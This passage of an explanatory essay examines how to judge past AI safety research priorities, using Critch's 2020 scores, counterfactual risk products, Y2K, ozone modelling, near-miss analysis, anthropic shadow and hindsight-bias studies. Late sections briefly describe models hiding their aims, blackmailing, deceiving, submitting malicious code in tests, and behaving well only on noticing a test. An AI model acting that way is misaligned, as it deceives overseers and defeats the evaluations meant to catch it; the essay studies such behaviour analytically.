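# Hindsight bias and the missing ground truth in scoring past AI safety research priorities

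## What a research priority claims, and which parts can be checked

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of the field worries about the worst case, an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or damage that permanently closes off humanity's future. The field's research directions have little in common technically. Some researchers study the inner workings of trained models, others try to keep systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions, and a few prove theorems about rational agents. Funding and researchers' time are limited, so for more than a decade funders and researchers have had to judge which directions would do most to prevent a catastrophe.

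People now ask who judged AI safety research priorities well in the past. No AI catastrophe has happened, and nobody knows of one that research averted, so they can't answer by checking the outcome. They are also prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was after learning it.

A research priority judgment is a claim, made on a given date, about how much a research direction would help prevent a catastrophe. Organisations make these judgments when they draw up agendas. For example, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, lists four areas of risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most cognitive work): misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Shah and colleagues chose to concentrate on technical work against the first two. Individuals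 also make these judgments when asked. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), McLean asked 17 specialists which research direction would reduce existential risk the most, and how. They were most excited about mechanistic interpretability (working out the computations inside a model), tests of a model's behaviour from the outside, and research on governance.

A survey of research directions can leave out priority judgments. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a long report from 2020, describes many directions and explicitly does not rank them. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, who had spent two years on that report, published his own scores in November 2020 in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. Critch (2020) gave ten established areas marks out of ten for their helpfulness to existential safety, for what a safety-minded researcher would learn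 by studying them, and for their neglect in 2015, 2020 and 2030. He called the scores "entirely subjective" and said that he had deferred to almost nobody.

| Area | What researchers in it do | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Keep systems reliable when conditions differ from training | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
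| Agent foundations | Develop definitions and theorems about agency | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Train several AI agents that interact | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Infer what people want in a form that can steer a system | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimization | Stop systems from causing unintended changes during a task | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
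| Human-robot interaction | Design how people and machines deal with each other | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | Make a system's reasoning intelligible to people | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Constrain automated decisions to meet a standard of fairness | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Build algorithms for group decisions | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Make AI developers and their systems answerable | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

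To mark a judgment right or wrong, an evaluator needs a ground truth, which is a known outcome to compare it with. A weather forecaster gets one the next morning. An evaluator can also choose whether to judge ex ante, using what people knew at the time, or ex post, using what people know afterwards. The table mixes the two, because Critch wrote the 2015 neglect scores in 2020, with five more years of knowledge, whereas the 2030 scores are forecasts.

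Any such score depends on a threat model, an account of how AI would cause a catastrophe. *Threat Models*, a short reference entry by Pfau, Multicore and Quinn, gives a definition from Rohin Shah of DeepMind. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah splits a threat model into a development model of how people arrive at AGI and a risk model of how AGI then leads to catastrophe. A solution designed without a development model may not apply to the systems people build, and researchers who lack a risk model hardly know what to look for.

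*Clarifying AI X-risk*, which DeepMind's AGI safety team published in 2022, sets out a threat model. Its development model is scaled-up deep learning, with further training on human feedback and few fundamental innovations still to come. In its risk model, flawed feedback and badly generalized goals produce a system that plans towards ends its designers did not intend. The system seeks power and hides its aims, and society responds inadequately to the warning signs. The team asked which story was most likely if misaligned AI does cause a catastrophe, and left open how probable the catastrophe was. A threat model can therefore identify which research would help without establishing how great the danger is.

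Critch expected the hardest risks to come from interactions among many AI systems and many institutions. That is largely why he gave computational social choice a 7 in his table and gave preference learning, which concerns one system and one user, a 1.

### The claim as a product

Helping to prevent a catastrophe is a matter of counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the research. McLean put this to the interviewees as a thought experiment: imagine a world where catastrophe would have come without the safety community's efforts, and did not come because of them. What had the community done? A full answer needs several things to go right in a row, and a priority claim becomes easier to inspect when one writes it as a product:

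*reduction in risk = T × Y × U × R*

- *T* is the probability that the threat ends in catastrophe if nobody does the research.
- *Y* is the probability that the research yields something usable.
- *U* is the probability that, given a usable result, developers or governments use it in time.
- *R* is the share of the threat's probability that this use then removes.

To use invented numbers, if *T* is 10%, *Y* is 30%, *U* is 50% and *R* is 20%, the research lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points. Someone who accepts the first three figures but puts *R* at 2% gets 0.03 points, and will rate the project a tenth as valuable even though they agree about whether it would work and who would use it.

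Unlike the other factors, which are probabilities, *R* is measured against what would have happened without the research, and it can be negative. If another group would have found the same method soon enough anyway, *R* is zero, however good the method is.

Risk analysts have long written risk itself as a product. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use hazard × exposure × vulnerability and illustrate it with a chemical plant, whose owner can switch to milder chemicals, build far from towns, or give the workers protective clothing. They treat the multiplication sign as notional, showing only that the factors interact. They also warn against demanding that every researcher trace a direct line from a project to a particular failure, because that leaves out diffuse influences such as safety culture, competitive pressure and the cost of safety features. The warning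 applies to the four-factor product too. That product suits a method that blocks a known failure much better than it suits fairness research, which Critch gave a 6 partly in the hope that it would get engineers thinking about society at all. An evaluator can add a separate product for each indirect route and sum them, but must then guess many more numbers.

Even so, separating the factors in the product shows the reasons behind a score. Preference learning scores 1 in Critch's table because of *R*. He expected better-aligned products to reach the market sooner and leave less time for treaties. The score does not reflect doubt about *Y* or *U*, since he expected companies to adopt the work eagerly to model consumers just well enough to sell them things. Agent foundations scores 3 for a different reason. He thought that work aimed at real ethical problems could be extremely helpful, but that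 arbitrary contributions might serve manipulation as easily as safety.

### Three senses of "they were right"

Someone who praises a past priority by saying "they were right" may mean that the forecast about AI was right, that the research succeeded and developers adopted it, or that the research lowered the risk of catastrophe. These claims are easy to confuse. Critch recalls concluding in 2011 that deep learning would probably take off and that a great deal of alignment work would then be necessary. He writes that, to the extent he was right to worry then, he is right to worry now about preference learning and narrow alignment work taking off. The 2011 forecast is decent evidence that he can predict that a technology will take off, but much weaker evidence about whether preference learning and narrow alignment work make a catastrophe more likely. In terms of the product, a good forecast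 about AI bears mostly on *T*, and *T* can be high while a given line of research does nothing about it.

Adoption is stronger evidence for *Y* and *U*, but it can't show whether Critch was right to give preference learning 1 out of 10. Preference learning is the area behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs. Researchers still dispute RLHF's net effect on risk. Critch expected the area to be widely adopted when he scored it, and an enthusiast who would have given it 9 would have expected the same.

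Research can also succeed and spread without making the world safer. The argument against robustness research in Critch's post is that progress will mostly let companies deploy more AI sooner. That holds if companies release a system once it reaches a fixed level of reliability, because research then brings the release forward without making the released system more reliable. If companies instead trade reliability against speed, some of the progress makes products safer. Whether robustness deserves its score of 1 therefore depends partly on how companies decide when to release systems, which robustness experiments don't measure.

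In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger describes a "ditch of danger", where partial success at alignment can be worse than failure. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but a somewhat better aligned one does useful work, so the incentive to deploy it is huge even though it remains untrustworthy. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* describes a related measurement problem. A researcher can raise a model's score on a safety metric with or without raising its general capabilities, and the metric alone does not distinguish the two cases. The paper recommends that researchers report both the safety metric and general capabilities to demonstrate a reduction in total risk.

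Critch made the general version of his argument in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024). He argued that whether a technical advance makes people safer depends on who receives it and what they do with it, and that companies almost immediately use the ability to make AI do what they want to ship products faster. One commenter objected that this depends on a particular view of the danger. If the main risk is that nobody can specify a goal that a powerful system could safely pursue, and AI obeying the wrong people is a much smaller risk, then work on obedience helps in expectation, even if it speeds everything up. The objection is a good one, but it relies on a threat model to show that the research is valuable, and the fact that companies adopted the research is still not evidence of its value.

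### Checking the 2020 table

The neglect column is the one in the table that an evaluator could check, with some preparation. Critch defines neglect as technical progress relative to how much he thinks is needed. He says that "buzz" does not count, though it may predict progress, so counting papers or researchers would measure the wrong thing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that standardized data for tracking progress over time do not exist for fairness, privacy and explainability, so an evaluator could not simply look up progress in those areas. Critch could score the areas again in 2030, but his view of how much progress is needed may have changed by then. By his definition, an area can become more neglected just because he has grown more worried.

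The fix is to list in advance the technical results each area needs, then count how many exist in 2030. The scores also depend on how neglect is defined. For human-robot interaction, Critch's table gives neglect scores of 5, 4 and 3, but he would have put 4, 3 and 2 for readers who want an outsized influence on a small field. That one-point difference is as large as the whole change he forecasts for the area between 2020 and 2030. The definition should matter less for larger forecast changes. He expects neglect to fall from 6 to 2 for interpretability, because companies will find they need it to develop products faster, and from 4 to 0 for multi-agent reinforcement learning. If most of the interpretability results listed in advance still don't exist in 2030, his forecast for that area was wrong.

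The helpfulness column can't be checked even with this kind of preparation. The 8 for interpretability has no unit or deadline, and no event would confirm it. One could rewrite it as a more precise claim, for example that a hundred additional interpretability researchers from 2021 onwards would lower the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 by half a percentage point, compared with the same world without them. That version has a unit, a baseline and a deadline, but it still has no ground truth, because only one of the two worlds will ever exist. Whether a catastrophe happens in that world is weak evidence of a half-point change in its probability.

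Some of the reasoning behind the score is easier to test. Critch argues that technical research helps mainly by showing that a demand on AI companies is feasible, which makes the demand harder for them to dismiss and easier for governments to impose. A historian could look into whether interpretability results are followed by laws requiring interpretability. If they are, that would support a high *U* but would not change *R*.

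Funders, researchers and critics would use these scores to make different decisions. A funder has to choose the next grant and decide whether to keep trusting the advisers who picked the last ones, so funders most need *R* and the counterfactual behind it. Critch was writing for students and established researchers thinking of changing field, who have to choose where to spend some years of work. They may still have reason to choose an area with a low helpfulness score. Agent foundations, for example, scores 3 for helpfulness but has the highest educational value in the table. Critics want to know whether the field's advice is worth following at all, and they have the least evidence to use. The 17 specialists McLean asked about the safety community's mistakes did not agree. Some blamed it for feeding a race by supporting the leading AI companies, and others blamed it for advocating an unhelpful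 pause.

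## What the absence of a catastrophe shows

AI has not caused a catastrophe so far, and people explain this in at least four ways. Perhaps the danger never existed, or perhaps researchers averted it. Perhaps it still lies ahead, because nobody has yet built a system that could cause a catastrophe. Or perhaps the danger was real, nobody reduced it, and the world was lucky.

A funder who paid for safety research in 2015 wasted the money if the danger never existed, and may have helped save billions of lives if researchers averted it. If the danger lies ahead, it is too early to judge the funder. If the world escaped the danger by luck, the funder was right to worry but picked research that didn't help.

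A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. A ratio of 10 turns even odds into 10 to 1, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Applying this to a record without a catastrophe requires an annual probability of catastrophe for each explanation. If that probability is *p* and stays the same from year to year, the probability of *n* years in a row without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives this probability for five years, using invented values of *p*.

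| Explanation | Annual risk | Probability of five quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| There was hardly any danger | 0.2% | 0.990 |
| Research halved a 2% risk | 1% | 0.951 |
| The danger lies ahead | 0% so far | 1.000 |
| The risk was 2%, research did nothing, and the world was lucky | 2% | 0.904 |

Five years without a catastrophe are about 1.1 times as likely if the annual risk is 0.2% as if it is 2% (0.990 / 0.904). Someone who started at 50% for each would end at 52% for the lower figure. The evidence is even weaker for judging whether research reduced the risk. Five such years are 1.05 times as likely if the research halved a 2% annual risk as if it did nothing, which would move an undecided person from 50% to 51% in favour of halving.

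Evidence from additional quiet years accumulates slowly. At these rates, it takes about 127 quiet years before the record favours the 0.2% risk over the 2% risk by 10 to 1, and about 227 before it favours a halving of the risk over no effect by the same ratio. The record is more useful against extreme forecasts. At an annual risk of 50%, the probability of five quiet years is only 3%, so five quiet years are strong evidence against that forecast.

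Complete success is the hardest case. If research had removed a 2% risk entirely, five quiet years would have had a probability of 1, exactly as if there had been no risk in the first place. The ratio between the two explanations is then 1 however long the quiet lasts. People often call this the prevention paradox: the better the prevention works, the more it looks unnecessary. (Epidemiologists use the same name for a different problem, that a measure which helps a whole population may offer little to each person in it.)

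Scientists and engineers in other fields have met this difficulty and sometimes got past it, by finding something to observe besides the quiet.

### Modelling the world that was avoided

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to restrict CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and production largely stopped. The ozone layer is still there, but a sceptic could ask whether it would have survived without the restrictions.

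*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world without the agreements to limit ozone-depleting substances. The model combined the atmosphere's chemistry, circulation and absorption of radiation, with production of these substances growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, 17% of the ozone present in 1980 was gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2060, the ultraviolet radiation that burns skin had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

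In that world, ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere held steady until about 2053, then collapsed to nearly zero by 2058. Someone who judged the danger by the tropical readings would have been reassured for decades, until about five years before the ozone was nearly gone.

The simulation is persuasive because independent evidence supports its parts. Chemists had measured the reactions in laboratories, and other scientists had observed ozone loss in the atmosphere. The reactions behind the simulated tropical collapse already occur in the Antarctic ozone hole. The weakest part is the assumption about industry, that CFC production would grow by 3% a year and so double about every 23 years. If companies had moved away from CFCs for their own reasons, the damage would have come later or been smaller.

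Nobody has a comparable model for AI. Such a model would have to start from an amount of safety research, predict how the resulting systems behave, then predict who deploys them and what happens next. Researchers have measured how some abilities of AI models improve with computing power and data, but not how often flawed training leads to catastrophe. Threat models such as DeepMind's describe the steps in words. A modeller could assign numbers to those steps and run a simulation, but would have to assume the probability of catastrophe and the effect of the research, which are the quantities in dispute. Isolating the effect of a single line of research would be even harder.

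### Comparing the prepared with the unprepared

The Year 2000 bug, or Y2K, allows another kind of test. Early programmers saved storage space by recording years with two digits, so a computer might read "00" as 1900. In the late 1990s many people expected widespread failures on 1 January 2000, and governments and companies checked and rewrote enormous amounts of code. Americans spent an estimated $100 billion. Very little went wrong when the date arrived.

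In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem concluded that the threat had been real and the spending necessary. Bruce McConnell, who directed an international centre for coordinating the repairs, also credited them with averting a crisis (USINFO, 2000). The economist John Quiggin had argued in 1999 that the problem was overstated, and he thought the absence of a catastrophe proved him right. That absence alone could not have settled the disagreement.

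But countries and firms had prepared to very different degrees. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, gave the example of Italy, where the official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and repairs covered only critical systems. A British taskforce had advised travellers to stay away from Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Italy had no serious trouble. Many small businesses and schools, including some in English-speaking countries, had not made their systems compliant, and they had no serious trouble either.

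Some invented numbers show why this is better evidence than quiet alone. Suppose Italy had a 90% chance of a quiet January if the bug was minor, and a 20% chance if only thorough repairs could prevent disaster. A quiet January then favors the minor-bug explanation by a factor of 4.5. It would take about 80 quiet years to favor a 0.2% annual risk over a 2% annual risk that strongly.

Defenders of the spending had several replies, each of which is a reason to raise the 20%. The Senate committee suggested that foreign countries had done a lot of work in the last two months of 1999, that multinational companies had fixed their sites abroad, and that staff had been ready to switch to manual operation. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) similarly argued that large companies in Italy and Spain had never ignored the problem, and that the countries that started early spent more partly because they helped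 the latecomers. If these replies raise the 20% to 60%, the ratio drops from 4.5 to 1.5.

Quiggin found the replies unconvincing. One was that the unprepared countries used fewer computers. He thought this was plausible for very poor countries but absurd for Italy, and he noted that by the standard account of the bug, places with old mainframes and old code should have suffered most. Another was that these countries borrowed other people's fixes. He thought this conflicted with the claim that engineers had to check huge numbers of individual devices. If borrowing did work, he asked, why had Australia not done the same? Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion on repairs. His question is a good one because a country can overpay for protection even when the threat is real.

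The comparison also depends on people reporting their failures. The Senate committee noticed that 32 countries had listed no incidents on an official international website, although reliable news services had reported incidents in many of them. Its chairman, Robert Bennett, attributed some of the missing reports to embarrassment, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. At least one poorly prepared country, the Gambia, did have major problems, according to Rankin in *Rankin On Thursday*. That one example shows that the bug existed but not how much damage was typical.

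The most informative evidence came from tests before the date. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% of embedded chips (the small processors inside lifts, pumps and other equipment) to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, testing pointed to a failure rate of 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower. Because the testers measured the hazard itself, this figure counts strongly against the forecasts of failing infrastructure, however one explains why so little failed in January.

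The absence of a Y2K catastrophe doesn't show how much trouble unrepaired financial software would have caused. Surveys before the rollover found that over 70% of companies had already had Y2K glitches. Most of those companies fixed the glitches without the public noticing. Big companies in most rich countries had repaired their main systems by January 2000, so there are few unrepaired systems to compare them with.

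Officials had little reason to evaluate the repairs afterwards, and Quiggin found no serious evaluation of their costs and benefits in Australia or elsewhere. He also noticed that the incentives had favored full repairs from the start. Anyone who recommended fixing systems only after they failed risked the blame for a disaster, whereas anyone who recommended full repairs could credit the repairs if nothing happened. People who recommend AI safety research can likewise credit the research if no catastrophe occurs.

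Comparing prepared countries with unprepared ones mostly isn't possible for AI, because a catastrophe on the scale the field worries about would reach both. One could still compare AI companies that do more safety work with those that do less, and count smaller harms such as models that deceive their users. But companies copy one another's safety methods, as latecomers did with Y2K repairs, so a careless company may look safe because it borrowed from a careful one.

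### Learning from near misses

A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but did not. Near misses are more common than disasters, so a record with no disasters may still contain many near misses.

Nuclear engineers study near misses using a method called accident precursor analysis. A nuclear plant has several layers of safeguards, and a serious accident usually requires all of them to fail. Single safeguards fail much more often. When one does, the engineers look at which others were still working and calculate the probability that the event would have damaged the reactor core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission runs such a programme for American plants.

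Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a cooling pump stops. The backup pump fails one time in 50 and the emergency supply fails one time in 100, so if the two fail independently, the stoppage had a 1 in 5,000 chance of leading to core damage. Ten such events a year imply an annual accident risk of about 0.2%, and a hundred imply about 2%. An inspector can tell ten events from a hundred within a year, but someone who waits for accidents needs more than a century to get 10-to-1 evidence for one of these risks over the other.

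The calculation works only if the engineers know the path from the small failure to the large one. Frosch's *Notes toward a Theory of Accident Precursors and Catastrophic System Failure* begins with the rhyme in which a missing horseshoe nail leads to the loss of a rider, then a battle, then a kingdom. Most missing nails lead only to a lost shoe, and the rhyme doesn't show how many blacksmiths' mistakes it takes to lose a kingdom. Engineers can estimate the equivalent number for a nuclear plant because they have drawings of the plant and long records of how often pumps and valves fail. Their estimate can still be wrong if they treat two safeguards as independent when one flood would disable both.

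People without such a calculation often mistake a near miss for a success. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by chance. The raters judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful one and much more favourably than the one who failed, although only luck separated the near miss from a failure.

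Dillon and Tinsley then asked people to operate a simulated Mars rover and decide whether to risk damaging its wheels. In one experiment, described in a supplement to the paper, all the participants read the same data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group took more risk. Its members felt safer, even though they already had the failure data and the near misses gave them little reason to think that the rover was safer.

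How people respond to a near miss seems to depend on how it is described. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) summarises later experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin. They found that people underestimated later dangers when they thought of a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but became more careful when they thought of it as a disaster that almost happened. The same event, such as a storm that turned away at the last moment, can be described either way.

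It is unclear how generally people find near misses more reassuring than alarming. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace safety professionals, overstates the evidence when it calls the research on this "unequivocal". *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter*, a study of injury risk on Irish farms, reviews several studies in which farmers became more cautious after a close call and others in which they became less cautious. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, cites research on two hurricanes in 1996 that found no sign that South Carolina residents took the second less seriously because the first had missed the state.

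An evaluator has to ask why a close call ended well before counting it for or against past safety work. If a safeguard prevented the harm, the event is some evidence that its designers chose well, but if chance prevented it, the event is only evidence of danger.

### Whether survivors can learn from surviving

Some researchers doubt that years without a catastrophe are even weak evidence of low risk when the catastrophe is human extinction. Nobody would be here to record an extinction, so every observer finds a past without one, however high the risk was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this leads people to underestimate any risk that could have wiped them out. They mention AI but wrote mostly about natural risks, such as asteroids and giant volcanic eruptions.

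In their example, a huge eruption has probability *P* = 0.5 in a given period, and humanity survives an eruption with probability *Q* = 0.1. There are survivors if no eruption happens, which has probability 0.5, or if one happens and people live through it, which has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Of the cases with survivors, 0.05 / 0.55, or one in eleven, contain an eruption. The true probability of an eruption is 5.5 times that share. This factor grows without limit as eruptions become deadlier, and Ćirković and his co-authors concluded that people should have "no confidence" in estimates from history for events that would certainly cause extinction.

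Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. If *P* is 0.5, survivors should expect to find eruptions at a lower rate than that in their past. But survivors have to estimate *P*, and their long survival is evidence that eruptions are rare, because frequent deadly eruptions would probably have killed their ancestors. Thomas argues that the two effects cancel.

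He imagines Jack, who lives in the *n*th generation of humans and knows *Q*. Jack checks the geological record and finds eruptions before *k* of the *n* generations, none of them fatal. For any given value of *P*, the probability of that record is proportional to

*Pᵏ* × (1 − *P*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × *Qᵏ*

The last factor is the probability that humanity survives *k* eruptions. It doesn't contain *P*, so it doesn't affect which value of *P* best fits the record. The rest of the formula is the same as for a coin that landed heads *k* times in *n* flips, and it is highest when *P* equals *k*/*n*. With a long enough record, Jack's estimate of *P* should therefore be close to *k*/*n*. Ćirković and colleagues' formula for a series of disasters has the same form, with survival in a separate factor, which seems to me to support Thomas.

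Thomas also compares Jack with Jill, who has studied the same record of the Earth but lives on Mars, where no eruption could have killed her. Unlike Jack, she could have observed a dead Earth. Yet they have the same evidence about eruptions, and Thomas sees no reason why they should draw different conclusions from it.

The idea of a shadow gets much of its appeal from ordinary survivorship bias, the error of counting only the cases that remained visible. Thomas describes a man who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and is impressed that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. He has learned nothing about the diet, because he chose only people who had already lived to 100. If he had picked ten people on the diet when they were young and all had reached 100, he would have learned a lot. Survivorship bias does affect comparisons between research directions, since the abandoned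 ones are easy to forget, but Thomas argues that humanity's own survival need not be a case of it.

His argument can be contested because the number of people who ever live depends on whether a fatal eruption happens. On some theories of probability, learning which person one is gives evidence about how many people there are, which could change the calculation. Thomas replies that people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, and that puzzles about not knowing who one is should not overturn this. He expects this to remain controversial. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also argues that the simple estimate from the historical record is probably fine, but acknowledges that many smart people disagree.

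Whether survivors can learn from having survived makes very little difference for AI. If Thomas is right that they can, surviving five years favours an annual extinction risk of 0.2% over one of 2% by a factor of about 1.1. Someone who gave each estimate a 50% chance would then give the lower one 52%. If survivors can learn nothing from surviving, the factor is 1 and that person stays at 50%. The problem doesn't arise for disasters that leave witnesses, or for near misses.

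### The AI record in 2026

In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. A change that large requires evidence roughly 8 to 19 times more probable if AI will not cause extinction than if it will. Years without a catastrophe are much weaker evidence than that. Dalrymple changed his estimate because he found the models better aligned than he had expected.

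The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso went further and left his AI safety job, seeing "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argues that models learn to understand human values from the human text they train on. He also thinks progress has been smooth enough for developers to fail many times and learn from their mistakes.

Whether good behaviour can justify such a large update depends on the threat model. Someone who expected AI to have no grasp of human values should change their mind after seeing models that understand and mostly follow them. But in the threat model that DeepMind's safety team published in 2022, a dangerous system hides its aims. Such a system would also behave well in tests, so good behaviour is barely evidence against that threat model. The large number of well-behaved conversations adds little, because they come from a few models with similar training.

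Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed that the crucial difficulty is overseeing systems smarter than people. On this view, there has been no catastrophe because the danger lies ahead. That may be correct, but those who hold this view should state in advance which abilities a model must have before its behavior counts as a real test. Otherwise they can postpone the test each time a more capable model behaves well.

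Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, made a related complaint in a December 2025 talk. Many people became more worried in 2023 when Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, behaved strangely and menacingly. Carlsmith argued that anyone who became more worried because of Sydney must also become less worried when later models don't behave like that. He thinks some people want to learn from alignment's failures but not its successes.

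Probability theory supports him. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, thinks there is a 25% chance that the next model will misbehave badly, and would raise the estimate to 30% if it did. Good behaviour must then lower the estimate to about 16.7%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 20%. It is legitimate for good behaviour to move the estimate only a third as much as bad behaviour would, since this person expected good behaviour, but it is not legitimate for the estimate to stay at 20%.

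The rule applies equally to people who have become less worried. They also have to count the results of experiments designed to provoke misbehaviour, which have produced blackmail, deception and cheating, according to Transformer. Or suppose a model with internet access submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test that wasn't designed to provoke this, and nobody was harmed. Anyone who had lowered their estimate of the risk because models behaved well should then raise it somewhat.

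It is harder to determine by how much. A nuclear engineer would ask which safeguards were still in place and how often they fail. If the testers had switched off some of the model's usual safeguards, a model in ordinary use would have faced at least one more barrier. But nobody has failure rates for these barriers, as engineers do for pumps and valves, and nobody has mapped the many steps from one malicious contribution to a global catastrophe. Such an incident might be a precursor in the engineers' sense, but no one could yet calculate the probability that it would lead to a catastrophe.

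Unlike nuclear engineers, the testers could run the event again. They could tell the model, for example, that its target was a real person with no part in the test. If it still attacked just as often, that would weaken the comforting explanation that it attacked only because it thought everything was a simulation. Results from a newer model could be harder to interpret. If it attacked less often but also remarked more often that it was in a test, it might have held back only because it had noticed the test, which a dangerous model would also do. Comparing the runs in which the model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't would help show whether it had improved, although a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

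## How knowing what happened distorts judgments of foresight

An evaluator who today scores a safety priority from 2016 knows things that nobody knew then: language models became the centre of AI research, companies adopted RLHF, and no catastrophe has followed so far. To judge the priority by what was known at the time, the evaluator has to set this knowledge aside, and fifty years of psychological research have shown that people do this badly.

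### The founding experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff started this research in 1975 with *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted 2003). In one experiment, students in Israel read about 150 words on a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The passage gave some reason to expect either side to win. The Gurkhas were few, but they were brave and fought on ground that suited them, while the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Fischhoff listed four possible outcomes and asked the students how probable each had been, given the passage. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying that one of the outcomes had really happened, and for three of these groups the sentence was false.

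| Outcome | Probability given by students who read no outcome | Probability given by students who read that this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran the same test with a near-riot in Atlanta and with two patients in therapy. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The outcome also changed which details seemed to matter. Students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of the officers' hard-won caution at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1.

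Fischhoff then asked new students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. The average rise was still 9.2 points. When he asked others to guess the answers of students who didn't know the outcome, the average rise was 8.7 points.

None of these students had made an earlier forecast. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested people who had. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Israeli students estimated the probability of 15 possible outcomes of a trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Weeks or months afterwards, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall their estimates, and then to say which events they thought had happened. For events they thought had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered higher probabilities than they had given (67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months).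 For events they thought hadn't happened, only 57% mostly remembered lower probabilities than they had given.

Students who had given an event a 20% chance typically remembered giving it about 61% if they thought it had happened, and about 20% if they thought it hadn't, according to a line fitted to the median answers. Ordinary forgetting doesn't explain this. It tends to pull remembered figures towards the middle of the scale, so it should have lowered the figures for the events that happened, most of which the students had considered likely.

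### How large the effect is

Later studies found a modest average effect. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17. They calculated that the bias would change nobody's decision in some conditions, and at most the decisions of 7–27% of people. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of those who don't. The effect was larger for trivia questions than for real events and case histories, so an evaluator of old research agendas should probably expect a below-average effect.

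Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the experiment in which students had to ignore the outcome. FORRT's replication database, in the entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, reports that they found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. Pooling all their comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations. FORRT also lists a failed replication by Pinto in 2024, but its summary is so similar to the Brazilian study's that both may describe the same data. The bias is probably real, since many other designs have produced it, but its size varies too much for an evaluator to correct a verdict by subtracting a fixed amount, such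 as ten points.

### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

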